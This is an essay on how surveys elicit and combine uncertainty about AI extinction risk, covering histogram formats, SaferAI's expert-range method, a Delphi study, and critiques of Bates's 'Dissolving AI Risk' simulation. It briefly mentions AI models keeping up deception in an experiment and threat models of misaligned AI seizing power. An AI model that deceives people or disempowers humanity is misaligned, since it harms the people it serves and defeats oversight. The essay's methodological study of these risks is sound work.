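The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the truth is an even split between two bins and somebody reports 80% and 20%, it is about 0.22. The table gives the sum of the divergences for the four distributions. Its last column is from a separate survey, in which 500 people gave their real expectations for Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in 2020.

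| Format | What the respondent gives | Total divergence | Standard deviation of beliefs about Trump's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski | Most likely value, two bounds and their probabilities | 0.28 | 5.4 points |
| Quantile | The median and the two quartiles, with a chance to correct them | 0.65 | 7.5 points |
| Balls in bins | 100 balls | 0.91 | 13.1 points |
| Wide interval | Most likely value, chance of under 40% and of over 60% | 1.31 | 17.9 points |
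| Narrow interval | Most likely value, chance of under 45% and of over 55% | 1.48 | 16.3 points |

Balls in bins did badly mainly on the lopsided distributions. In the narrower of these, the average vote share was 67%, but the curve fitted to the balls averaged only 60%, closer to the middle of the scale. Manski's questions gave 67%. This is worrying for a histogram about AI extinction, because many respondents think the probability is close to zero, so their spreads would be very lopsided.

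The two experiments compared histograms with different formats, which may be partly why they seem to disagree. Goldstein and Rothschild compared balls with seven position questions that evidently confused people, and gave every possible value its own bin. Leemann and colleagues used bins that covered ranges of vote share, and compared them with formats that included Manski's. They also scored a curve for the whole group, so their result is weaker evidence of whether any one person's answer was right.

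The analysis also favored Manski's format somewhat, because Leemann and colleagues created the true distributions from the same family of curves (beta distributions) that they later fitted to the answers. They assumed that beliefs have a single peak, and they say that balls in bins would suit beliefs with several peaks. D, whose credence is split evenly between 1% and 19%, has two peaks, so D would have trouble with even the first question, which asks for the most likely value.

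The Trump figures are the most troubling for comparing people's uncertainty. Leemann and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so the groups should have been about equally sure of the result. Yet the standard deviation was more than three times as large with the wide-interval questions as with Manski's. They call the wider answers implausible, given what we know about American elections. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI extinction, so a survey on it could find great uncertainty or very little depending on the format, and we would have no way to tell which was right.

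The formats took about the same time, with medians between 149 and 200 seconds. That is a lot of time for one question in a long survey, but not in a survey about AI risk.

### How the bins change the answer

Whoever designs a histogram question has to choose the bin edges, and respondents may take those edges as hints. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) tested this in a Frankfurt laboratory with 282 people. Participants predicted quantities such as the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature in Frankfurt on a past day. Half divided 100% among four preset bins.

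The other half gave three predictions under different penalties. In one, the penalty for guessing too low was three times the penalty for guessing too high. The best guess is then the number that the person thinks the truth has a 75% chance of falling below, because a slightly higher guess would add as much expected penalty as it removed. Reversing the penalties gives the 25% point, and equal penalties give the median. With this method, people don't have to state probabilities or see bins that might influence their answers.

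The bins led to overconfident distributions in eight of the fifteen situations tested, with the truth falling at the edges too often. The penalty method did not produce this pattern and was quicker. But people who knew little gave more accurate answers with bins, and their guesses were less likely to be too high or too low overall.

This makes sense if the bins served as anchors. Eyting and Schmidt had divided the possible values into four equal parts, so the edges gave useful information. In one task the target was a random number from 0 to 99, and somebody who put 25% in each bin would have been exactly right. An expert who puts 25% in each of B's four bands gets a 27.6% chance of extinction, but has no such reason to think it correct.

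Preset bins helped less once people knew more. Participants who learned that the first digit of the random number was 3 knew that it was in the thirties, but could only put 100% on a bin running from about 25 to 50. A person who is confident that extinction has a probability of one in a million has the same problem with a bin for "under 1%". Eyting and Schmidt recommend their method when no single set of bins would suit everyone, which is clearly true of AI risk. However, the penalties can't be calculated until the true value is known, so the method can't be used to pay anyone for a prediction about the probability of extinction.

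Filling in a histogram could also change how sure people feel. Earlier research had suggested that it makes them less overconfident, because they have to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, thought that design flaws in those studies made the results hard to interpret. They ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences and then rated their confidence. An earlier poster, *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2021), reports that the ten studies had 11,157 participants in total.

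Hu reports in *Opportunities and Risks in Belief Distribution Elicitations* that building a distribution can sometimes make overconfidence worse. So a questionnaire shouldn't use a histogram to correct overconfidence about AI. If it also asks for a single p(doom) and a confidence rating, some respondents should give those before they see the histogram, so that the analyst can check whether the histogram affected those answers.

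The spreads people enter also depend on how easy the tool is to use. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan (2023) tested their own tool, Click-and-Drag, against text boxes, sliders and a screen like the one on a popular forecasting website. The fewest people dropped out with Click-and-Drag. They also came closest to a fixed target distribution with it, and liked it best. When respondents predicted temperatures in New York City for 2022 and 2042, Click-and-Drag gave smoother distributions with fewer odd spikes. Lower dropout would be particularly useful in a survey on AI risk, where people who give up on a difficult question may hold different views from those who finish it.

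### Using these formats for AI extinction

Manski's questions could be adapted fairly easily to the probability of extinction, since a vote share is also a number between 0 and 100%. B might call 5% the most likely figure and give bounds of 1% and 50%, with a 10% chance that the right figure is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. This partly answers Smithson's complaint that respondents have no criterion for setting bounds, because B can put the bounds anywhere as long as B also says how much credence lies outside them.

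But these five numbers leave B's mean very uncertain, because they place 85% of B's credence somewhere between 1% and 50%. With the same midpoints as before for the two outer bands, the mean could be anything from about 5%, if all of that credence were at the bottom, to 46%, if it were all at the top. An analyst would have to fit a curve to narrow this down, and Eyting and Schmidt warn that the width of a fitted distribution depends heavily on the type of curve. An estimate from B's four bands would depend less on that choice, because the bands show that most of the 85% lies below 10%.

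The scoring can't be adapted to AI risk. Goldstein and Rothschild knew which balls people had seen, and the votes for Trump were eventually counted, so in both cases the bins held quantities that somebody could observe. The dementia study is closer to the AI question because its respondents gave ranges of probability for a single event in their own lives. But researchers can follow those respondents and check whether about 20% of the people who said 20% develop dementia. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, because every respondent is judging the same single event.

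Designers could still test whether people understand bands of probability. They could adapt Goldstein and Rothschild's task by showing respondents 100 bags, each labelled with its percentage of red balls, and choosing one at random. Respondents would say how much credence they put on the chosen bag having under 1% red balls, 1 to 10%, and so on. The designer would know the correct answers, and could include many bags with under 1% red balls to see how people handle very low probabilities. If respondents did well, it would be harder to blame odd answers about AI on the format. Respondents might still have no settled spread of credence over probabilities of extinction to report.

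## Asking AI risk experts for a lowest, highest and best estimate

People with no settled view on the probability of extinction may still know a good deal about a narrower question, such as how often ransomware gangs get past a company's defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking experts for a range and a best guess on each of these narrower questions, then combining the answers into an estimate of AI risk. The researchers, who work at the AI risk management group SaferAI, have so far tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks that use AI. They think it would also work for loss of control over AI, but they haven't shown that.

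### Splitting a risk into steps

Murray and colleagues start from a scenario, such as criminals using a language model to help attack small companies with ransomware. The risk depends on how many groups try this, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does. Success requires several steps, such as running code on the victim's machines, gaining administrator rights and collecting files to use for extortion. The team first estimates each figure for criminals without AI, using incident reports and past cases. Experts then estimate how a language model would change each figure.

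To gauge how capable this imaginary model is, the experts look at a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and assume it is the hardest one the model can reliably solve. They might then estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used the same approach for a single step, the development and deployment of malware.

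Splitting a risk into steps gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer, but the list of steps will miss some of the routes an attacker could take. An expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for those routes. Experts may also imagine a different mechanism at each step, and the combined estimate may then not describe any coherent attack.

### The IDEA protocol

The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) traces it to requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency began in 2011.

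In SaferAI's version, each expert first studies the scenario alone, gives estimates and writes down the reasons for them. A facilitator then leads a group discussion, mainly about where the experts disagree most. Afterwards each expert can revise their estimates, and the analysts combine the revised figures mathematically, without requiring the experts to agree. The discussion is meant to let experts share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. It might have revealed Tang's unusual reading of "exist by 2100" on Bensinger's chart.

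For every figure, and for each level of AI capability, Murray and colleagues ask the following:

1. "Realistically, what do you think the lowest plausible value" of the figure will be?
2. The same question about the highest plausible value.
3. "Realistically, what is your best guess" for the figure?
4. How confident the expert is that the interval "could capture the true value", as a number between 50% and 100%.

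Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest estimates first so that experts consider evidence for unusual values before they settle on a best guess. They include the words "realistically" and "plausible" to discourage experts from giving bounds of 0% and 100%, which are sure to contain the true value but uninformative. The last question has a minimum of 50% because a lower answer would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which experts rarely believe.

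### Three questions or four

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking all four questions about quantities. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the confidence question because experts find it difficult to give second-order probabilities. Murray and colleagues nevertheless ask all four questions about every figure, including probabilities.

Asking for a range around a probability can be defended in the cyber scenarios, because the probabilities there are success rates. Murray and colleagues, who also use language models as estimators, tell the models that the chance of success varies from one attempt to another and ask for the average. Criminals make many attempts, so this average could in principle be measured. An expert can therefore be 70% confident in a range for it, just as they can for the number of attacks. The IDEA guide allows the four-question format for percentages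 and ratios.

Extinction is a single event, so a survey that followed the guide would ask B only three questions. B might give a lowest estimate of 1%, a highest of 50% and a best of 5%, which is an imprecise probability with a best guess added. These answers don't show how much credence B puts outside the range. If the survey also asked the fourth question, B could answer 85%. That would largely answer Smithson's complaint about asking for bounds, but it still wouldn't show how the other 15% divides between "under 1%" and "over 50%". With the midpoints used earlier, moving all of that 15% from one side to the other changes B's mean by about 11 percentage points. Manski's format avoids this problem because it has separate questions for the two sides.

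### Turning a range into a distribution

An analyst who wants a full distribution has to fit a curve to the four answers. Hemming and colleagues warn that their questions weren't designed for this. The questions don't specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, and Hemming and colleagues say nobody has yet done the testing needed for a standard way of fitting curves.

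Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value. For probabilities they fit a beta distribution, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities such as the number of attacks they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here m is the best guess, and a and b are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. With m at 10 attacks a year, a at 2 and b at 40, the mean is 13.7. The analyst adjusts a and b until the probability the curve gives to the expert's own range matches the expert's stated confidence, so a and b usually lie outside that range.

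Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 8% and a range of 2 to 20%, and is 60% confident in the range. A beta curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match a peak and both ends of a range. The table shows two reasonable compromises.

| How the analyst fits the curve | Most likely value | Credence below 2% | Credence above 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 8%, with 60% of credence inside the range | 8% | 4% | 36% | 18% |
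| 20% of credence on each side of the range | 0% | 20% | 20% | 12% |

The expert gave the same four answers in both cases, but one mean is 50% higher than the other. Keeping the peak at 8% forces most of the remaining credence above 20%, which the expert may not have intended. Dividing that credence equally makes probabilities near zero the most likely, which contradicts the expert's best guess. An analyst could avoid the choice by showing the expert the fitted curve and asking whether it looks right.

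### Putting ranges on one scale

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. An expert who gives a range of 2 to 20% with 60% confidence is less certain than one who gives the same range with 90% confidence. An analyst might therefore convert every range to the same confidence level, such as 80%.

The simplest way is to stretch each range in proportion:

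new end = best guess + (old end − best guess) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

For the expert whose best guess is 8%, going from 60% to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 4/3. The lower end moves from 6 points below the best guess to 8, and the upper end from 12 points above to 16, so the new range is 0 to 24%. At 90% confidence the range would be −1 to 26%, which is impossible, and cutting it off at zero would only hide the problem.

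A lower end of 0% is a serious defect for small probabilities because, like the bottom column of Bensinger's chart, it hides the differences between very small ones. Those differences may be the main disagreement in a survey about extinction. The proportional rule also tends to stretch ranges too little. On a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence requires a range about 1.5 times as wide.

Stretching the odds instead of the percentages keeps the result above zero. The odds are 1 to 11.5 at 8% and 1 to 49 at 2%, which is smaller by a factor of 4.26. Raising that factor to the power 4/3 gives 6.9, so the new lower end has odds of about 1 to 79, or 1.2%. The upper end becomes 26%. Murray and colleagues fit each curve directly to the confidence the expert stated, so they don't stretch ranges.

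### What nine experts estimated

The results are in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one attack scenario. They differed greatly in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty, which suggests that some of them found the fourth question hard to answer.

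The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, while estimates of a quantity have no such limit. They also disagreed more about harder benchmark tasks, which required them to imagine AI further beyond what they knew. Estimating extinction risk would require them to imagine even more capable AI.

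SaferAI built nine scenarios. In seven of them, the estimates implied that the best AI systems available at the time already increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them mainly so that other experts can identify which step they disagree with, which is harder with only a p(doom).

### Does the procedure reduce overconfidence?

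An expert is overconfident if their ranges contain the truth less often than they claim. If someone gives ten ranges with 70% confidence, about seven should contain the truth. Hemming and colleagues say that the four-question format reduced overconfidence in earlier work by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, and that a single round of discussion makes answers more accurate. Those tests used questions whose answers researchers could look up or wait for. The nine experts' ranges can't be checked that way because the AI systems they imagined were hypothetical.

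Murray and colleagues ran a small test of their review process. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the written reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that it might contain false values. They had cut the chance that criminals could collect a victim's files from 90% to 25%, and the expert replied that he didn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle. They had also raised the chance of running code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%. He called that "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

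Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. But they tested only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and his objections to two of the three false figures were mild. The test also doesn't show whether ranges are wide enough. For running code, the team's original range was 20 to 90% and the reviewer proposed 40 to 80%. He may have proposed a narrower range because he knew more than the team or because he was overconfident.

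### Language models standing in for experts

One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. In the cyber report, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts'. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, and their estimate of the total risk was also lower.

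The most worrying result for measuring uncertainty is that the simulated experts were more confident in their answers than the human experts, especially about very capable AI. The published instructions include a warning that the language model has been overconfident in the past, but its ranges were still narrower than the human ones. The human ranges may have been too wide, but nobody can check this without known answers. Agreement among the five simulated specialists is also weak evidence, because a single model produced all their answers and probably made the same mistakes in each role. Researchers who want to know how unsure experts are should therefore survey human experts.

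*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. Murray is one of its authors, so some of the criticism comes from inside the project. The paper says that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, and that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers in them. An expert who thinks that SaferAI has listed the wrong steps can't express this by widening the range on any one of them.

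### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The MIT study that IDM reported on, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, but its questions measure a different kind of uncertainty. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and comments, and then revise their own answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

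For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. For AI with dangerous capabilities, experts gave catastrophe an average credence of 21.5% without new measures and about 12% with them.

Saeri and colleagues chose this format so that experts could express uncertainty about the amount of harm. They didn't ask the experts how unsure they were about a probability, so people like C and D would again give the same answer. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4%, is for the panel's average, like the margins of error in the AI Impacts surveys.

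The revisions might give a rough idea of how firmly the experts held their estimates. An expert who moved from 30 points to 15 after reading other people's comments probably hadn't been very sure of the 30. But the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, so some people may have left theirs unchanged to save time, and others may have moved just to be nearer the group. Asking each expert for the lowest and highest number of points they could plausibly have put on "catastrophic" would have been more informative. Doing this for every risk under both assumptions would have lengthened an already long survey, but Saeri and colleagues could have done it for one or two of the risks on which the experts disagreed most, such as dangerous capabilities.

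## Averaging over uncertain steps in "Dissolving AI Risk"

SaferAI's experts gave a range for each step of an attack. It is easier to ask a larger group for one number per step and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. The health economist Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bates argues that the distribution of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself.

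Bates was competing for a prize from the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted people to challenge its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bates estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and thought the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%.

### Six steps and 42 people

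The steps are adapted from Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to take power from humanity by 2070, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith called these numbers subjective and unstable. Bates dropped the 2070 deadline and the first step, about whether anyone could build such AI, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Bates then surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as experts, some only marginally.

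| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets access to things that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
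| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The average in each row is a geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converts the result back into a probability. A single answer of 0% would make the average zero, so Bates changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, which made an answer of 100% count as less certain than an answer of 99.9%.

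Bates deliberately gave survey respondents no way to enter a spread of probabilities, because the simulation would produce a distribution from the group's answers. Some respondents complained that their credence had two peaks, so they couldn't answer accurately with a single number.

Bates borrowed the simulation method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The computer randomly picks one respondent's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. Bates ran this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and their geometric mean of odds was the headline 1.6%.

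### Why so many products are low

The pattern appears with only two steps. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, we give those two values equal credence, and learning one step's probability would not change our credences about the other's.

| Probabilities of the two steps | Credence | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 25% | 1% |
| One 10%, the other 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% |

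The median product is 9%, but the mean is 25%. Each step is symmetric around 50%, yet three-quarters of the credence is on products of 9% or less. One low step makes the product low, and a high step can't offset it, because multiplying by a probability never raises the product. With four such steps, the median is 0.81% and the mean is 6.25%, so the mean goes from less than three times the median to nearly eight times.

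Bates makes a correct point that is easy to overlook, but it doesn't imply that people who ignore the uncertainty overestimate the risk. When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Here that is 50% × 50% = 25%, the same result someone would get by using a single middle estimate for each step.

The survey results confirm that the simulation spread the risk out without lowering its mean. Bates contrasts a "naïve" 18.7% with the 1.6% that comes from taking uncertainty into account. But when a reader asked for the product of the six arithmetic means, Bates calculated 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.65%. The fall to 1.6% appears only if the final average is geometric.

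### The coin that comes up heads 10% of the time

A commenter who worked for the foundation behind the Future Fund, but had no part in the prizes, objected to that choice of average. If a fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins is tossed next, and one lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%, what is the chance that the second toss lands heads?

The arithmetic mean gives 50%, which is correct. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The same calculation gives 9.9% for tails, so the probabilities of heads and tails would add up to about 20%, though one of them has to happen.

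Bates had used the geometric mean of odds rather than probabilities, but had written only "geometric mean" in most of the text and later corrected the wording. The geometric mean of odds passes this particular test. The odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 multiply to 1, so their geometric mean is also 1, which is a probability of 50%.

The geometric mean of odds passes only because the example is symmetric. If a fair coin replaces the 99% coin, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 9.95, a probability of 9.1%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25.5%. Repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times would produce about 255 heads, not 91.

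The commenter also showed how using the wrong average could cost money. In the example, a gamble pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. At the arithmetic mean of 25%, the gamble is worth $5 on average, so a person who cares only about expected winnings should accept it. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make the gamble look like an average loss of $11.

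Another reader found a contradiction in the essay's results. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk of catastrophe was above 35%. If we take those credences literally, these worlds add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.66 percentage points, to the overall probability. The overall probability therefore can't be 1.6%, even if every other world is safe.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox doesn't justify the lower figure. The paradox is that we seem to have good reason to expect many alien civilisations but see none. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours. The expected number is 5 billion, yet an empty sky would be no surprise. The average number of civilisations is misleading here, but the chance of an empty sky is still an arithmetic mean, of 100% and 0%. Sandberg and colleagues wanted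 a probability of that kind, the chance that we are alone. In the AI case, the simulated quantity is already the probability of the event we care about, so the overall probability is its mean.

### Bates's replies

Bates did not defend the 1.6% figure strongly. In replies, Bates called the geometric mean of odds a weak preference and accepted that someone could reasonably choose the arithmetic mean. Bates also pointed out that the contest allowed entrants to use a different conception of probability from the fund's.

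Bates argued for the geometric mean of odds because it is a respectable way to combine forecasts from several people, but even that is disputed. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, considers two experts who say 1% and 10% when we have no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. If exactly one expert has the right figure, 5.5% is correct, for the same reason as with the coins. Whichever rule is best for combining forecasts, the 5,000 products aren't forecasts that anyone made. Each mixes answers from up to six people, and Bates interprets the results as worlds we might be living in, only one of which is real.

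A few extreme answers also had a large effect on the headline estimate. At a reader's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose to around 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had missed.

The main reply was that any average leaves out information needed to decide what to do. Bates imagines buying a house in a neighbourhood where the risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. A builder then explains that houses wired by Smith have a 50% risk and all the others 1%. No house has a 10% risk, and the owner of a 1% house should act quite differently from the owner of a 50% house, so the first step is to find out who did the wiring.

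This is a good argument for investigating. But until the owner finds out who wired the house, the risk to use in setting an insurance premium is still 10%. The example also works because somebody can look this up. Bates suggests that funders study whether a misaligned AI could disempower humanity, because the answers on that step did most to separate simulated worlds with under 3% risk from those with over 35%. The experts also differed most from the whole group on that step. These results show where respondents disagree, but not whether research could settle the question.

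A distribution can also look more informative than it is. The critic with the coins describes drawing a ball from one of several urns, with a 10% chance overall that the ball is dangerous. The share of dangerous balls could be 1% in half the urns and 19% in the other half, or it could be 99.1% in a tenth of the urns and 0.1% in the rest. In the second arrangement, we have a 90% chance of picking a low-risk urn, but the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is still 10%. A safety measure that works only after we have picked an urn may be worth less in that arrangement, and one that changes which urn we pick may be worth more. A funder therefore has to know what distinguishes Bates's "low-risk worlds", and whether anyone can affect it, before using them to guide spending.

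### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the answers is correct even if the steps affect one another, provided each answer assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But the simulation draws each answer separately, which also assumes that learning the right figure for one step would not change our estimate for another. That assumption seems doubtful. If alignment turns out to be harder than we thought because AI systems are very good at deception, containing them will probably be harder too.

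In the two-step example, suppose one unknown fact determines both probabilities, so that they are either both 10% or both 90%. The product is then 1% or 81%, with equal credence on each, and its mean is 41%, compared with 25% when the two probabilities are independent.

One commenter invented two forecasters to show how large this effect can get. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Their answers imply a chance of catastrophe of one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, so the mean of their views is 47%. If we shuffle their answers, the mean is only 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 possible combinations contain at least one 10% from Aida. Shuffling almost eliminates Bjorn's view, although we meant to give it half the weight.

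Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations between people's answers, mostly involving the step on alignment. Another reader proposed a more direct check, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the simulation. Bates did so:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
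| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers account for a small part of the difference between the rows. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when people are unsure by a factor of ten or more. That may be fair for the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the estimated risk and puts it above the Future Fund's 15%.

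It isn't obvious which row to prefer. If pessimists give high answers to every question simply out of temperament, shuffling may usefully cancel out some of that effect. But if their answers come from a coherent theory of why AI is dangerous, shuffling separates answers that belong together. The arithmetic mean ranges from about 10% to 17% depending on the row, and neither figure is close to 1.6%.

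Respondents to the survey also estimated the whole risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds for these estimates was 23.2%. Bates considers the answers consistent because this is close to 18.7%, the product of the group's average answers for the six steps. But the products of each person's own answers average 2.3% by the same measure, a tenth of the direct estimate. Raising answers of 0% to 1% may explain part of the gap, since a direct estimate then can't fall below 1% but the product of six answers can. Even so, at least some respondents evidently didn't believe the product of their own answers, which is a reason for caution about the steps themselves.

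Asking each person for a spread on every step wouldn't show how the steps are connected. The survey designer would have to ask about that separately. For instance, they could ask B twice to spread credence over the chance of containing a misaligned AI, first supposing that the right figure for "alignment is hard" is 10%, then supposing that it is 90%. If B's two spreads were about the same, an analyst could reasonably treat B's uncertainty about the two steps as independent.

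### What the list of steps does to the answer

Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) examines similar problems in a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity has four ways to survive: AI development hits a technical limit, people ban it, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%.

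Grossi argues that 50% is too generous for the last of these. People would probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the successful kinds of oversight depend on alignment, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. If a third depend on alignment, a third on a ban and a third on neither, it rises to 10.4%. A careful person would use the same formula but adjust the probabilities for what has already gone wrong. Some of Bates's respondents may have forgotten to make this adjustment, which would make their products too low.

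The number of items on the list also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding a category for survival stories nobody has thought of. Giving this category a 50% chance of failing halves the chance of doom to 3.1%. If it contains four stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number here. Bates anticipated a related complaint, that anyone could lower the risk by adding obscure steps, and merged some of the six steps to leave four. Very low products became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

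Merging steps doesn't test the assumption that everything has to go wrong before a catastrophe happens. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued instead that catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to prevent it. Suppose survival requires two safeguards, and each has a 10% or 90% chance of holding, as in the earlier example. The chance of survival is then 1%, 9% or 81%, so the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 91% or 19%, with a median of 91% and a mean of 75%. With the same uncertainty about each step, Bates's method would lead us to conclude that we probably live in a high-risk world.

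Bates replied that people who favour such a model should publish one with probabilities. A search of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

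## Separating evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Bates treated disagreement among 42 people as uncertainty, but each of them still had to give a probability for every step. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability is often the wrong tool for questions about AI catastrophe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow, published the brief in May. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how certain they are that it will occur and how certain they are that it won't.

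Lohn divides uncertainty into randomness and ignorance, which risk analysts call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When you roll a die, not knowing which side will come up is randomness, and not knowing what is on the sides is ignorance. Probability handles randomness well, as with cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. Lohn thinks our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. He cites an experiment in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but points out that experts still don't know when a model would deceive people or how society would respond.

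Many people who use probabilities would reply that a credence already covers both kinds of uncertainty. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's post about September's argument over the 10% figure, draws a distinction similar to Lohn's but still accepts percentages, as long as everyone understands them as subjective confidence.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so you can be 1/6 certain that the next roll will be a star. The two blank sides leave four that could have stars, so a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

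He records this as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose three numbers add up to 1. C is certainty that the event will occur, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two technical terms follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists medicine, defence, finance and climate change among the fields that have used it.

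The die also illustrates a spread over physical chances. The hidden sides could have zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest of these chances, and the range between them has no weights. Giving each of the four chances a weight of 25% would produce a mean of 5/12, or about 42%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always bound a probability this neatly, especially after an analyst has combined experts who disagree.

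### Getting a probability back out

In a footnote Lohn gives a formula for turning a triplet into a probability:

probability = C / (C + N)

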